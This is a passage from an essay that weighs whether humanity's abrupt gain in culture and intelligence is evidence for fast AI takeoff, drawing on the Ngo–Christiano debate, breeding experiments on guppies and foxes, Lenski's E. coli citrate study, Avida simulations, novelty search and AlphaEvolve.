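Ngo gave slightly more weight, 45%, to the explanation that selection doesn't directly favour cultural skills. A speaker gains nothing from language without a listener. Trust is also a problem, since speakers may lie, and listeners may take useful information and give nothing back. Christiano's account fits this explanation best, as does Shah's view that evolution was not selecting for culture at all.

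Boyd and Richerson analysed a related problem, that of an imitator with nobody to imitate. In their model, some individuals learn a skill alone, with probability δ. Imitators first look at *n* members of the previous generation, copy the skill if any of them has it, and otherwise try alone. The skill raises fitness by *D*, and the ability to imitate costs *K*. If the environment never changes and both ways of learning cost the same, imitation can spread when rare only if:

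(1 − (1 − δ)^*n*) × *D* × (1 − δ) > *K*

The first factor is the chance that at least one of the *n* animals has the skill. Suppose *n* is 10 and *D* is 0.2. If half of all animals can discover the skill alone, the left-hand side is about 0.1, so imitation spreads if it reduces fitness by less than 10%. If only one animal in a thousand can discover it, imitators hardly ever find anyone to copy, and imitation spreads only if it reduces fitness by less than about 0.2%. But once imitation is common and nearly everyone has the skill, the benefit of being able to imitate is almost 20% of fitness, a hundred times as much. Imitation therefore has the most trouble getting started with hard skills, where it would eventually be most valuable.

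A breeder could remove this barrier by selecting the best imitators, whether or not imitation helped them survive, and giving them skilled demonstrators to copy. The ability to imitate might then increase gradually from the start, as Christiano's argument suggests. Culture could still increase abruptly, because it would depend on how long the copied skills lasted.

The barrier may also be lower for simple skills than for complex ones such as metallurgy. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) reports that faithful copying evolves when individual learning is costly and infrequent, and evolves more robustly when the traits are simple and the problems easy.

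Ngo himself gave a reason to doubt that selection neglected culture. Altruistic behaviour often faces the same problem, because it helps others but disadvantages the individual, and it has evolved anyway, perhaps by starting among relatives before spreading. Laland has suggested that language began the same way. Since chimpanzees help one another, Ngo found it hard to see why early culture would have failed to emerge if it had been even more useful.

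Research on teaching in wild chimpanzees supports this doubt. Biologists count behaviour as teaching if it happens in a learner's presence, helps the learner, and leaves the teacher worse off or at least no better off. Musgrave, Morgan and colleagues (2016), in *Tool transfers are a form of teaching among chimpanzees*, found that chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle in central Africa let others have their termite-fishing probes. The owners then fished and ate less, and the recipients more. According to *Teaching varies with task complexity in wild chimpanzees* (2020), owners at Goualougo often moved to make the transfer easier, but chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania typically refused requests for their probes. The researchers suggest that chimpanzees help more actively when the task is more complex.

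In *Savanna chimpanzee tool and fruit transfers facilitate the transmission of technological behaviours*, Sánchez-Megías, Barciela and colleagues (2026) recorded 33 transfers with camera traps in Senegal. Of the 27 in which they could identify both animals, 16 were between relatives, half of them from mother to offspring. In 14 of the 33, the recipient picked up a tool that the owner had just abandoned. In the other cases, owners used tools less afterwards and recipients used them more. Only one chimpanzee offered a tool unprompted.

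So selection on individuals doesn't rule out teaching that puts the teacher at a disadvantage, at least within families. If chimpanzees teach more where tasks are harder, perhaps they teach so little elsewhere because they have little to gain from it. That would support the explanation that culture's benefits come late. But letting an infant take a stick requires far less than describing how to make one. The evidence also has little bearing on the problem of trust in language, because the infant can see at once that the stick works, while a listener can't easily check a claim about food in the next valley.

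Ngo kept the credence at 45% mainly because of his own thought experiment. He imagined putting chimpanzees through strong artificial selection for a few thousand years and found it plausible that they would acquire useful cultural skills. Three thousand years is only about 120 chimpanzee generations. His intuition may be right, but whether chimpanzees would acquire these skills is the question in dispute.

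### Is culture too complex for an ape?

Ngo gave only 15% to the explanation that cultural skills are too complex, and thought it was the hardest to evaluate. It isn't clear, for example, whether the nested structure of human sentences required a complicated new adaptation or reflects patterns of thought that our ancestors already had.

Apes seem able to learn to imitate. Kalan and Tennie describe studies in which trainers taught captive apes to copy actions on command, and brain scans before and after the training showed structural changes that matched the apes' improvement. An ape that can learn to imitate within its own lifetime probably doesn't lack a large set of genes for imitation. Cumulative improvement also may not require much understanding. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* describes laboratory studies in which groups of people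 improved a technique over successive "generations" without understanding why it worked, as long as they copied the successful solutions. However, these people already had human memory and attention.

General intelligence doesn't seem to produce imitation automatically. Boyd and Richerson cite capuchin monkeys, which use tools, live in groups and can learn very demanding tasks, but showed no observational learning in good laboratory tests. A breeder might therefore get culture much sooner by selecting apes directly for imitation than by selecting only for intelligence.

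Language is a better candidate for a skill that was too complex. Ngo thinks the ease with which human infants learn it may have depended on earlier selection for general cognitive skills. If so, breeding chimpanzees for language might have achieved very little until they had those skills. Ngo counts this as evidence for fast takeoff, because developers might likewise add important skills quickly once their AI systems had the prerequisites.

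### Two histories behind one record

In the calculation with 18 steps, selection favoured better copying throughout. Christiano's account suggests instead that selection did not act on copying for most of the time since the split from chimpanzees, then began to favour it strongly. Both histories could leave a record of little culture for millions of years followed by a rapid rise.

The gains a breeder would have seen depend on how much each step of selection improves copying. Suppose that once selection begins to favour copying, each step removes a tenth of the remaining errors instead of adding one percentage point of fidelity. Chain length then grows by about 11% a step and goes from 5 to 50 in 22 steps. If all 22 steps fell within the last few hundred thousand years, the rise would look sudden in the record. But a breeder who had selected for copying from the start would have seen steady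 percentage growth from the first step. About 30% of the total gain would have come in the last three steps, compared with two-thirds if each step added one percentage point.

The forecast therefore depends on how selection reduces errors, which nobody has measured in apes. Going from 80% to 81% fidelity removes one error in twenty, while going from 97% to 98% removes one in three. If each mutation fixes a similar share of the remaining errors, then assuming that each adds the same number of percentage points makes the late rise too steep.

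Archaeology can at least show whether our ancestors' ways of passing on knowledge changed suddenly. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, listed 103 cultural traits from the last 3.3 million years, from stone hammers to burials and eyed needles. For each trait, they judged the simplest kind of teaching or observation that would have kept it going, then checked their scores with specialists. They found no abrupt change, though change accelerated in some periods, especially 300,000 to 200,000 and 100,000 to 50,000 years ago. From about two million to 400,000 years ago, people learned mainly by close observation, with the practitioner intentionally helping. Explanation alongside demonstration then gradually took over. Simple repetition gave way to learning in ordered stages about 200,000 years ago.

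Colagè and d'Errico think this pattern is incompatible with a single biological change that produced modern cognition, and that modern language emerged gradually too. This counts against the idea that one late skill suddenly made all the others possible, and it fits the objection that skills became teachable a few at a time. It also makes it less likely that selection began to favor copying only at the last moment. However, they inferred the teaching from the objects, so a more complicated object almost inevitably counts as evidence of more complicated teaching. Their scores give the minimum teaching needed, and ancient people may have done more. A gradual change in teaching could also have had abrupt results, as the chain calculation shows.

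*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* describes an argument that selection for accurate copying grows stronger as there is more culture to learn. Better copying then produces more culture, which makes better copying more valuable. If so, selection would have favoured accurate copying weakly at first and strongly later, even if the environment stayed the same. A breeder who selected strongly from the beginning would have shortened the slow early period, but the apes might still have gained most of their culture near the end.

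### From 85% to a small update

Christiano's argument also requires that AI developers not overlook simple, powerful improvements for long periods, and Ngo gave that only a 30% chance. A commenter pointed out that these figures seemed to imply a large change of mind. If the argument needs both claims to be true, and they are independent, it has a 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% chance of working. The commenter asked why Ngo had reported only a small update towards very fast takeoff when the argument had an 85% chance of failing.

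The 85% figure assumes the two claims are independent, which is doubtful because Ngo said the two questions were closely tied. Without that assumption, the chance that at least one claim is false could be anywhere from 70% to 100%, given the same two credences. Even at 70%, Christiano's reply would be more likely to fail than to work, so the commenter's challenge still stands.

Ngo answered that he was arguing at the fourth level of a dispute. The first level was the claim that AI systems will improve themselves very quickly. The human example supported that claim, Christiano's argument about selection weakened that support, and Ngo's post weakened Christiano's argument. Ngo said that at each level we become less confident that we are arguing about the right thing and ignore more of the other considerations.

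A rough calculation shows how this can be reasonable. Suppose someone gives very fast takeoff a 20% chance if Christiano's reply works, because the human jump is then no evidence for it. If the reply fails, the jump has a Bayes factor of 3 and the chance rises to 43%. If they think the reply has a 50% chance of failing, their overall forecast is about 31%. Raising that 50% to 85% raises the forecast only to about 39%. With a Bayes factor of 1.5 instead of 3, the same change of mind would move the forecast by only two or three percentage points.

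An 85% chance that a reply fails is therefore very different from an 85% chance that the original conclusion is true. The commenter had similarly suggested that Yudkowsky's argument might easily be wrong for reasons Christiano hadn't given. Ngo also thought that settling the whole dispute would have relatively few implications for AI safety work, because even Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

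## What happens when experimenters change what is selected?

Biologists have changed what is selected in fish, foxes and bacteria and recorded the results, though nobody has bred chimpanzees for culture. Tetlock and Belkin wanted the principles behind a counterfactual to hold in other cases, and these experiments are about the closest anyone has come to testing this. The experiments show whether a trait under direct selection improves in small steps, and what happens to traits that nobody selects.

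### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the effect of one round of selection with a short formula:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the difference between a trait's average among the chosen parents and its average in their whole generation. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on. The response, R, is how much the trait's average changes in the next generation.

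Suppose apes average 50 points on a toolmaking test, with a standard deviation of 10, and a breeder keeps the best tenth. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chosen apes average about 67.5, so S is 17.5. With a heritability of 0.3, R is 0.3 × 17.5, or about 5 points, and the next generation averages about 55. The rest of the parents' advantage came from practice, luck and other things they can't pass on. If heritability and selection stay the same, ten generations add about 50 points in equal steps, much as Christiano would expect.

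Selection on one trait usually moves others too, because many genes affect more than one trait. *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* gives the version of the equation for several traits at once:

Δz = Gβ

Here β lists how strongly selection acts on each trait, G is a table of the traits' genetic variances and covariances, and Δz lists the resulting changes. In the ape example, the genetic variance of toolmaking is 30 (three-tenths of a total variance of 100) and the strength of selection is 17.5/100, or 0.175. Multiplying them gives about 5 points, as before. Now suppose the genes that improve toolmaking also tend to make apes bolder, with a genetic covariance of 15. Boldness then rises by 15 × 0.175, or about 2.6 points a generation, even though the breeder selects only for toolmaking.

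Selection against a side-effect trait can also slow or stop improvement in the target trait. If bold apes died young so often that selection on boldness had a strength of −0.35, the two effects on toolmaking would cancel, since 5.25 − 15 × 0.35 = 0. Toolmaking would stop improving even though it was heritable and the breeder kept choosing the best toolmakers.

Christiano's general claim was that measures nobody is optimising can change in almost any way, including sharply. The equation only partly supports this. A side-effect trait can go up or down, but under steady selection it changes as steadily as the target does. A sudden rise requires something the equation leaves out, such as a threshold or a new mutation.

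The equation predicts some real populations better than others. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* compared the equation's predictions for the plant *Brassica rapa* with three generations of artificial selection and eleven of selection by pollinators, and concluded that the plant's floral signals evolved predictably. *Assessing Multivariate Constraints to Evolution across Ten Long-Term Avian Studies* notes that most studies have found a discrepancy between the predicted and observed responses. In *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics*, selection for larger and for smaller bodies changed size in only one direction.

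Such failures occur partly because selection changes the quantities in the equation. *Analysis of historical selection in winter wheat* found the multi-trait version to be of limited practical use, partly because G is unlikely to stay constant in a population under selection. As helpful variants become common, less variation is left to select. If the heritability of toolmaking fell by a tenth each generation, the gains would shrink with it and never total more than about 52 points, however long the breeder continued. Further progress would have to come from new mutations, which the equation has no term for.

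### Breeding guppies for bigger brains

In the experiment closest to the dispute about apes, researchers selected for brain size in guppies, a small freshwater fish. They could weigh a guppy's brain only by dissecting the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two clutches before killing the parents, as *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes. They then compared the parents' brain weights with the weights expected for their body lengths. They started with three stocks of 75 pairs. In each stock, they bred a large-brained line from the offspring of the top quarter and a small-brained line from the offspring of the bottom quarter, and they repeated the selection every generation.

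Brain size responded quickly to selection. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports a 9% difference between the large-brained and small-brained lines after two generations. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports 13.6% by the fourth generation, and estimates for the fifth range from about 12.5% to 15.4%. A response this fast must have come mostly from genetic variants that the original fish already carried.

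These figures also show how badly a short trend can mislead. The difference between the guppy lines grew only about half as fast in the second pair of generations as in the first. If the two sets of lines moved equally far from the starting point, brains in the large-brained lines grew by about 1.6% a generation over the first four generations. Extrapolating that rate to apes gives the implausible result that they could make up the fourfold difference between chimpanzee and human brains in fewer than 90 generations, or about 2,200 years.

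In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) tested whether fish with bigger brains were also better at learning after two generations of selection. They put a card with four symbols at one end of a tank and a card with two at the other, and always put the food beside the same number. Then they removed the food and watched which way the fish swam first. Large-brained females chose the correct card more often than small-brained ones, but also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring.

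Two other biologists, Susan Healy and Candy Rowe, doubted that the test measured learning. They suggested, for example, that small-brained fish might have eaten less during training and so had fewer chances to connect the symbols with food. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the fish got no other food during the experiment and that all of them ate every day. Healy and Rowe also suggested that large-brained fish might simply prefer a certain number of symbols. Untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant preference, so this explanation is unlikely but not ruled out.

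Later results were mixed. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, found that large-brained males learned their way through a maze to a female faster. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that brain size made no difference to how 96 females learned a task in which the rewarded choice keeps switching. Selection had also changed other traits. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, found that larger brains were genetically correlated with a more proactive personality, so a large-brained fish might do better in some tests because it is bolder.

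The guppies make part of Christiano's story more believable. Variants for larger brains, and probably for better learning of some kinds, were available in an ordinary population. Larger-brained guppies also had smaller guts and fewer offspring, which may explain why natural selection had left those variants rare. Selecting for brain size despite these drawbacks produced results at once. The researchers compared only two groups at a time, so they couldn't tell whether learning rises smoothly with brain size or in steps. No guppy learned to do anything far beyond what guppies already do. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello said she was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies and wanted to see the same experiment in mammals such as mice.

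### Tame foxes

The best-known experiment on behaviour, which has run for much longer, began in 1959, when the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding the silver foxes from fur farms that were friendliest to people. *The domestication of the larynx* reports that within six generations the breeders also saw wagging tails, white spots, floppy ears and curly tails, none of which they had selected for. Researchers who bred wild-caught rats for tameness also saw changes in behaviour, physiology and brain chemistry that they had not selected for.

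Critics have pointed out that the foxes weren't wild when Belyaev started, so this may not be a clear case of selection for one trait abruptly producing several others. *Fear and Foxes* traces their ancestors to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers needed animals that would breed in captivity. *Being a Dog* says the Canadian population had already gone through more than 50 generations of selection for docility. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* compared skulls and found a bigger difference between wild foxes and ordinary farmed ones than between ordinary farmed foxes and Belyaev's tame ones. The samples were small, but they suggest much of the change in skull shape came before 1959.

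The cause of the side effects is also disputed. People often call them a "domestication syndrome", but *The taming of the neural crest* found that most domesticated mammals have only some of the features. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* attributes these features to changes in reproduction, so it is uncertain whether selecting for tameness caused them.

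None of this is a reason to doubt that selecting for tameness made the foxes tamer, but the claim that they transformed suddenly is weak because it depends on measuring change from 1959. Martin similarly suggested that the human jump might disappear from a graph that began when evolution started selecting our ancestors for general intelligence.

### One flask out of twelve

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain, identical except for a harmless marker. Unlike the guppies and foxes, which began with plenty of inherited variation, these populations began with almost none. The heritability of growth rate was therefore zero, and the breeder's equation would have predicted no response to selection. The populations adapted because new mutations kept arising.

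Every day, someone in Lenski's laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations. They compete for a small amount of glucose. The liquid also contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't take in when oxygen is present. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, explain that the citrate comes from a 1950 recipe for isolating mutants with penicillin, which later laboratories kept copying after they no longer needed it. For the bacteria, the citrate was an overhang, a large supply of food they could use if they gained one missing ability.

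For about 15 years none of the twelve populations used citrate, although each had gone through billions of mutations, enough for every ordinary single-letter change to its DNA to have occurred many times. Then one flask turned cloudy, and Blount searched the frozen samples that the laboratory keeps from every 500 generations. He found the first citrate users at generation 31,500, when they made up about 0.5% of the population (*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, 2011). They rose to 19%, fell back to about 1% at generation 33,000, and then took over as the population grew several-fold. Blount, Lenski and Losos report in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018) that the other eleven populations still hadn't acquired the ability after more than 65,000 generations.

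The gene for a citrate transporter had been switched off in the presence of oxygen. The key mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA, placing a copy of the gene next to a switch that works when oxygen is present. The first cells with this change used citrate very poorly, and the population grew only after further mutations improved this ability.

Nobody had changed the food, the temperature or the rule for which bacteria went into the next flask. So an abrupt gain doesn't require a change in what is selected, and anyone who explains the human jump by such a change needs evidence that the change took place. The size of the gain again depends on the measure. The cells' ability to use citrate was crude at first and improved over perhaps 2,000 generations. The number of cells, which had been falling as the cells evolved to be larger, showed no progress for about 33,000 generations and then leapt.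 In the other populations, fitness rose fast at first and then more and more slowly, as gradualists expect.

A gradualist can fairly reply that Lenski was selecting for growth, and that citrate use was only one way to grow. Blount and colleagues mention later experimenters who selected specifically for citrate use and obtained new mutants, though only with "prolonged, intense, and focused selection". So a more specific target does seem to make the ability easier to get, but that doesn't mean the ability would arrive gradually, because the transporter gene still has to acquire a working switch.

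### Restarting from the freezer

The ability could have taken so long to evolve because it needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time. Or it may have needed other mutations first, so that the chance of evolving it rose as they accumulated. In a study published in 2008, Blount and his colleagues tested this by reviving frozen bacteria from different points in the population's past and letting them evolve again. If the first explanation were right, old and recent ancestors should have been equally likely to evolve the ability.

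| Experiment | Attempts | New citrate users | Earliest ancestor that produced one | Chance of so late a pattern if history made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions, for 3,700 generations | 72 populations | 4 | Generation 30,500 | 0.9% |
| Plates with citrate as the only food, for 59 days | 340 plates | 5 | Generation 32,000 | 0.07% |
| The same on a larger scale, for 45 days | 2,800 cultures | 8 | Generation 20,000 | 8% |

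The largest experiment is the least convincing on its own, mainly because one ancestor from generation 20,000 produced two mutants. Together, the three experiments make it very unlikely that history was irrelevant. Blount estimated that the original strain acquires the ability less than once in about three trillion cell divisions, and the later strains about once in one and a half trillion, though the second figure comes from only two mutants. So the earlier mutations at least doubled the chance, and probably raised it much more, but the experiments were too small to measure how much.

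To test how the first step would have affected fitness if it had come sooner, Leon and colleagues inserted a working copy of the transporter gene into bacteria from many points in the population's history. In the original strain, it seemed to raise fitness by about 1%, close to the smallest effect their method could detect. In the strain where the step actually evolved, it raised fitness by a little over 2%. It was harmful in 11 of 23 other strains from before the change, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20%.

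So the first step toward using citrate was probably slightly useful from the beginning, but other mutations improved growth on glucose much more, and bacteria with those mutations would have outcompeted any early citrate users. Some of those successful mutations then made citrate use harmful for thousands of generations. The bacteria could benefit from citrate only after further mutations had undone the harm and easy improvements on glucose had become scarce.

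This complicates Shah's question to Ngo about whether a monkey with a little proto-culture would have more offspring. The bacteria suggest that a mildly useful trait can fail to spread for a very long time because selection favours other improvements more. The comparison with apes is loose, though, because Lenski's bacteria reproduce asexually. Useful mutations in two different cells can't combine, so one lineage has to displace the other, whereas an ape can inherit one mutation from each parent.

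### Gould, Conway Morris and the tape of life

Blount designed his replays around a much larger thought experiment. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the distant past and letting it run again. He thought the result would be utterly different each time, and doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve again in a million replays. Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, answered that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited", citing the many known cases of convergent evolution.

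The philosopher John Beatty has pointed out that Gould described his experiment in two ways. Sometimes the tape restarts from exactly the same conditions, and sometimes with a small change at the outset. The twelve flasks are a test of the first kind. In a test of the second kind, researchers took bacteria from each flask after 2,000 generations and moved them to a liquid with a different sugar, maltose. Because of their different histories, some coped far better than others at first, but after 1,000 generations in maltose most of the differences in fitness had gone.

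Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species. Populations in the same conditions usually improved in similar ways, especially in overall fitness, though often through different mutations. Populations whose histories had diverged more beforehand became less alike. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports both patterns in one experiment. Many populations acquired the same mutations, but some of those mutations depended on earlier ones.

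The evidence from nature is harder to weigh, because biologists notice the lineages that converged but seldom know how many others faced the same conditions and didn't. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times among mammals, while elephants, chameleons and hominins each evolved only once. Other cases are ambiguous. Woodpeckers dig grubs out of wood with a beak and a long tongue, and the aye-aye, a lemur, does it with its teeth and a long thin finger. Whether these count as the same solution is a matter of taste. Blount and colleagues conclude that repeatable outcomes are common among close relatives and less likely among more distant ones, and they consider Gould's stronger view still debatable. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence* also treats the disagreement as a question about when evolution repeats itself. All of this concerns fairly short spans, and *Replaying the tape of life in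 the twenty-first century* warns that populations that converge on a nearby fitness peak in the short run may not reach the highest one in the long run.

Whether evolution would produce human-like intelligence again is a separate question from whether it would do so gradually, so neither Conway Morris's position nor Gould's settles the argument about jumps. If human-like intelligence were one of Conway Morris's limited destinations, most ape lineages might eventually reach it, but still do so suddenly. If Gould was right that our intelligence was a fluke, it could still have evolved in many small steps.

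Repeatability and gradualness have one cause in common, which is that the effect of each change doesn't depend on earlier changes. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that history wouldn't matter if every mutation had the same effect whatever came before it. Christiano's story about chimpanzees similarly works best if each improvement helps by itself. Citrate use didn't meet that condition, and it was both the least repeatable and the most abrupt outcome in Lenski's experiment.

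### Predicting the next generation and the next ability

Forecasts from these experiments are most reliable for traits that already vary among individuals in a population. Someone who measured the heritability of tameness or brain size could roughly predict how that trait would respond to a few generations of selection. Brain size responded to selection in all three guppy stocks, which is good evidence that the result wasn't due to chance. Side effects are harder to predict because they depend on genetic correlations that differ between species and change under selection.

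The arrival of a new ability is far harder to predict, even with the full record of the experiment. If each of Lenski's twelve populations had the same constant chance of evolving citrate use in every generation, one success in a combined 750,000 or so generations would put the average wait at about 750,000 generations. But one success is too few to estimate a rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval for the average wait runs from about 130,000 generations to about 30 million, or from 55 years in the laboratory to roughly 12,000. The replays also show that the chance wasn't constant, so the true uncertainty is even greater.

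Someone breeding apes for technological ability would have the same difficulty. They could forecast toolmaking scores fairly well for the next few generations. But if smelting copper depended on mutations that no ape yet had, a smooth rise in those scores would give them almost no idea when an ape would first smelt copper.

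## Does selecting directly for a goal make progress smoother?

Christiano assumes that a measure rises in small steps while it is being selected for. Whether this holds depends on the capability landscape and on how selection moves through it.

The possible designs can be thought of as places on a map, where similar designs are close together and the height of the ground is each design's score. Local search starts at one place, tries a small change, and keeps it unless the score falls. On a gentle slope, small changes bring small gains. On a plateau they make no difference, and at a cliff one small change brings a very large gain. A search can also get stuck on a low peak, where every small change lowers the score despite much higher ground elsewhere.

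Suppose a design consists of ten switches that all start off. At each attempt, the search flips one switch at random and keeps the result unless the score falls. If each switch that is on adds one point, the score climbs from 0 to 10 one point at a time. This takes about 29 attempts on average, and progress slows towards the end because fewer switches are still off.

If only the scoring changes, so that a design gets 10 points when all ten switches are on and none otherwise, the search still selects directly for the finished design. But every other combination scores zero, so the search moves among them at random. It takes nearly 1,200 attempts on average, and then a single flip raises the score from 0 to 10. With twenty switches, the search takes about 72 attempts under the original scoring and more than a million under the all-or-nothing scoring.

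Stepwise selection, which also rewards intermediate achievements, falls in between. If the first five switches are worth 5 points as a set and all ten are worth 10, the search takes about 160 attempts and usually makes two leaps of 5 points. The scoring in each version stays the same throughout, so these leaps can happen without changing what is selected for, as did the one in Lenski's flask of citrate users.

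### Following the steepest slope

The 2018 post *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* argues that direct selection may even make progress more abrupt. Evolution and steepest descent, a standard way of training neural networks by reducing an error score, both examine only nearby designs and move in whichever direction improves the score most. Such a process should come across cliffs, where small design changes improve the score sharply, more often than one that moves at random or pursues a different goal. The post combines this with its inference from the human jump that a lineage which gained so much in small steps had probably crossed such cliffs.

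The argument about steep directions holds for any large improvement that an available change would produce. If three available changes would add one point each and a fourth would add twenty, a process selecting for points will usually take the fourth early, while a process selecting for something else may never take it. Evolution can use only the mutations that occur, so it doesn't always follow the steepest direction, but a mutation with twice the advantage has about twice the chance of spreading.

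But direct selection also limits how large a jump can get, because it takes each large gain soon after it comes within reach, so no overhang builds up. Direct selection might therefore produce more jumps than neglect does, but smaller ones. The post includes the caveat that on some landscapes, selecting for a different measure would lead over cliffs that direct selection avoids.

Martin replied that evolution may have just wandered around this landscape until quite late, when selection began to favour intelligence. This weakens the inference to a cliff, because thousands of small gains would fit into the generations since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. Fossils can't show how many steps there were, but experimenters can record every step in a computer simulation.

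### Logic functions in Avida

Richard Lenski, who founded the twelve bacterial populations, also worked on an experiment in Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started each population with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that was 50 instructions long and could only reproduce. Organisms that performed any of nine logic functions earned extra processing time. The two simplest functions doubled an organism's supply, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks the positions where they match. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

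They then varied which functions earned a reward and left everything else the same.

| Functions that earned processing time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

The 50 populations rewarded only for EQU never evolved it, even though they tried more designs than the others, about 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million, because their genomes tended to be shorter and their generations faster. Selecting only for the final goal clearly worked far worse than rewarding simpler functions as well, but these failures don't show that success was impossible, since a true success rate of 6% would produce no successes in 50 populations about 5% of the time. EQU evolved in some populations whichever one or two simpler functions the researchers left unrewarded,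 so the list of rewards didn't have to be complete.

Even where stepwise selection worked, EQU appeared suddenly. The first organism that performed it differed from its parent by one mutation in 19 of the 23 successful populations, and by two in the other four. Those last mutations completed a structure that had taken far longer to build. In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change in the lineage. The organism had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 would have destroyed the ability. Simpler functions also relied on 22 of those 35.

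A test for EQU alone would have shown nothing for thousands of generations and then complete success, while a count of all the functions an organism could perform would have risen in smaller steps. Selection acted on processing time, which also rose in jumps. The mutation that produced EQU in this lineage destroyed another function that had multiplied processing time by four, so the net gain was roughly eightfold in one step.

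The mutation just before EQU appeared was harmful. It knocked out one of the simplest functions and cut the organism's fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed it, EQU disappeared. Three of the 23 lineages that evolved EQU depended on a harmful mutation immediately beforehand. A breeder who kept only the highest-scoring organisms would have discarded those three lineages one step before they evolved EQU.

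One result supports Christiano's view. In 20 of the 23 cases, the mutation that produced EQU would have been harmful if the environment had not rewarded EQU, mostly because it damaged other functions. A population could therefore stay one mutation away from a powerful ability indefinitely, because selection would remove that mutation whenever it appeared. If the environment then began to reward EQU, the population could acquire it very quickly. Christiano thinks chimpanzees had this kind of overhang.

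The researchers expected some readers to object that they had biased the result by choosing a goal that can be built from useful parts. They answered that evolutionary theory requires such parts. That is a good answer for evolution in general, but it doesn't settle whether technology can be built from parts that are each useful to an ape, or how large the last step would be.

### Rewarding robots for being different

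Intermediate rewards can also lead evolution away from the goal. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. They compared the obvious method, rewarding robots for finishing close to the goal, with novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards robots for finishing far from where others have finished. A third version chose parents at random. Each run tested up to 250,000 robots.

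| Maze | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Rewarding novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs succeeded | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, selecting robots for closeness to the goal did no better than selecting at random, even though closeness seems to give credit for every bit of progress. The maze had dead ends that led towards the goal, and a robot had to go through places that scored much worse to reach it. Robots that had gone all the way down a dead end lost points for turning back. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when you pull your fingers apart and lets go only when you push them together.

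Novelty search worked in the enclosed maze because the robots soon ran out of new places to finish that they could reach without learning the way through. With two outer walls gone, a robot could finish somewhere new just by heading in a slightly different direction, and novelty search almost always failed too. The experiment shows that a measure can be continuous, sensible and closely related to the goal and still be nearly useless as a selection target, but it doesn't show that ignoring the goal is generally better.

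In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious a goal is, the less the slope of the score helps a search reach it. The medium maze fits this, since rewarding closeness to the goal always worked there, though it took about three times as many robots as rewarding novelty. A technological civilisation is an extremely ambitious goal for monkeys, so if the argument applies to them, selecting for resemblance to one from the beginning might have taken longer to produce it than actual evolution did. But Lehman and Stanley designed their mazes to be deceptive, and nobody knows how deceptive the route from monkeys to a technological civilisation is.

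The maze experiments are better evidence of whether a search succeeds than of how smoothly it progresses. Lehman and Stanley's graphs show the average of 40 runs, which can hide jumps. If each run jumps from failure to success at a different time, the average rises in 40 small steps. Averaging the evolution of apes across many planets could hide jumps in the same way, but we have a record from only one planet.

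### When a language model proposes the mutations

In some recent evolutionary systems, a large language model replaces random mutation. The best known is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The model rewrites a program, and an evaluator runs the new version and scores it. As *ThetaEvolve* (2025) explains, a database stores the programs with their scores and supplies good earlier ones as starting points for later rounds.

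Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They found that it excelled when it could gradually improve a smooth score and sometimes struggled when it couldn't. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. AlphaEvolve did better and worked faster with a score based on the distances between the cylinders than with a count of how many touched. Both scores serve the same goal, but the count changes only when a movement makes or breaks a contact, so it doesn't reward bringing cylinders closer together as the distance-based score does.

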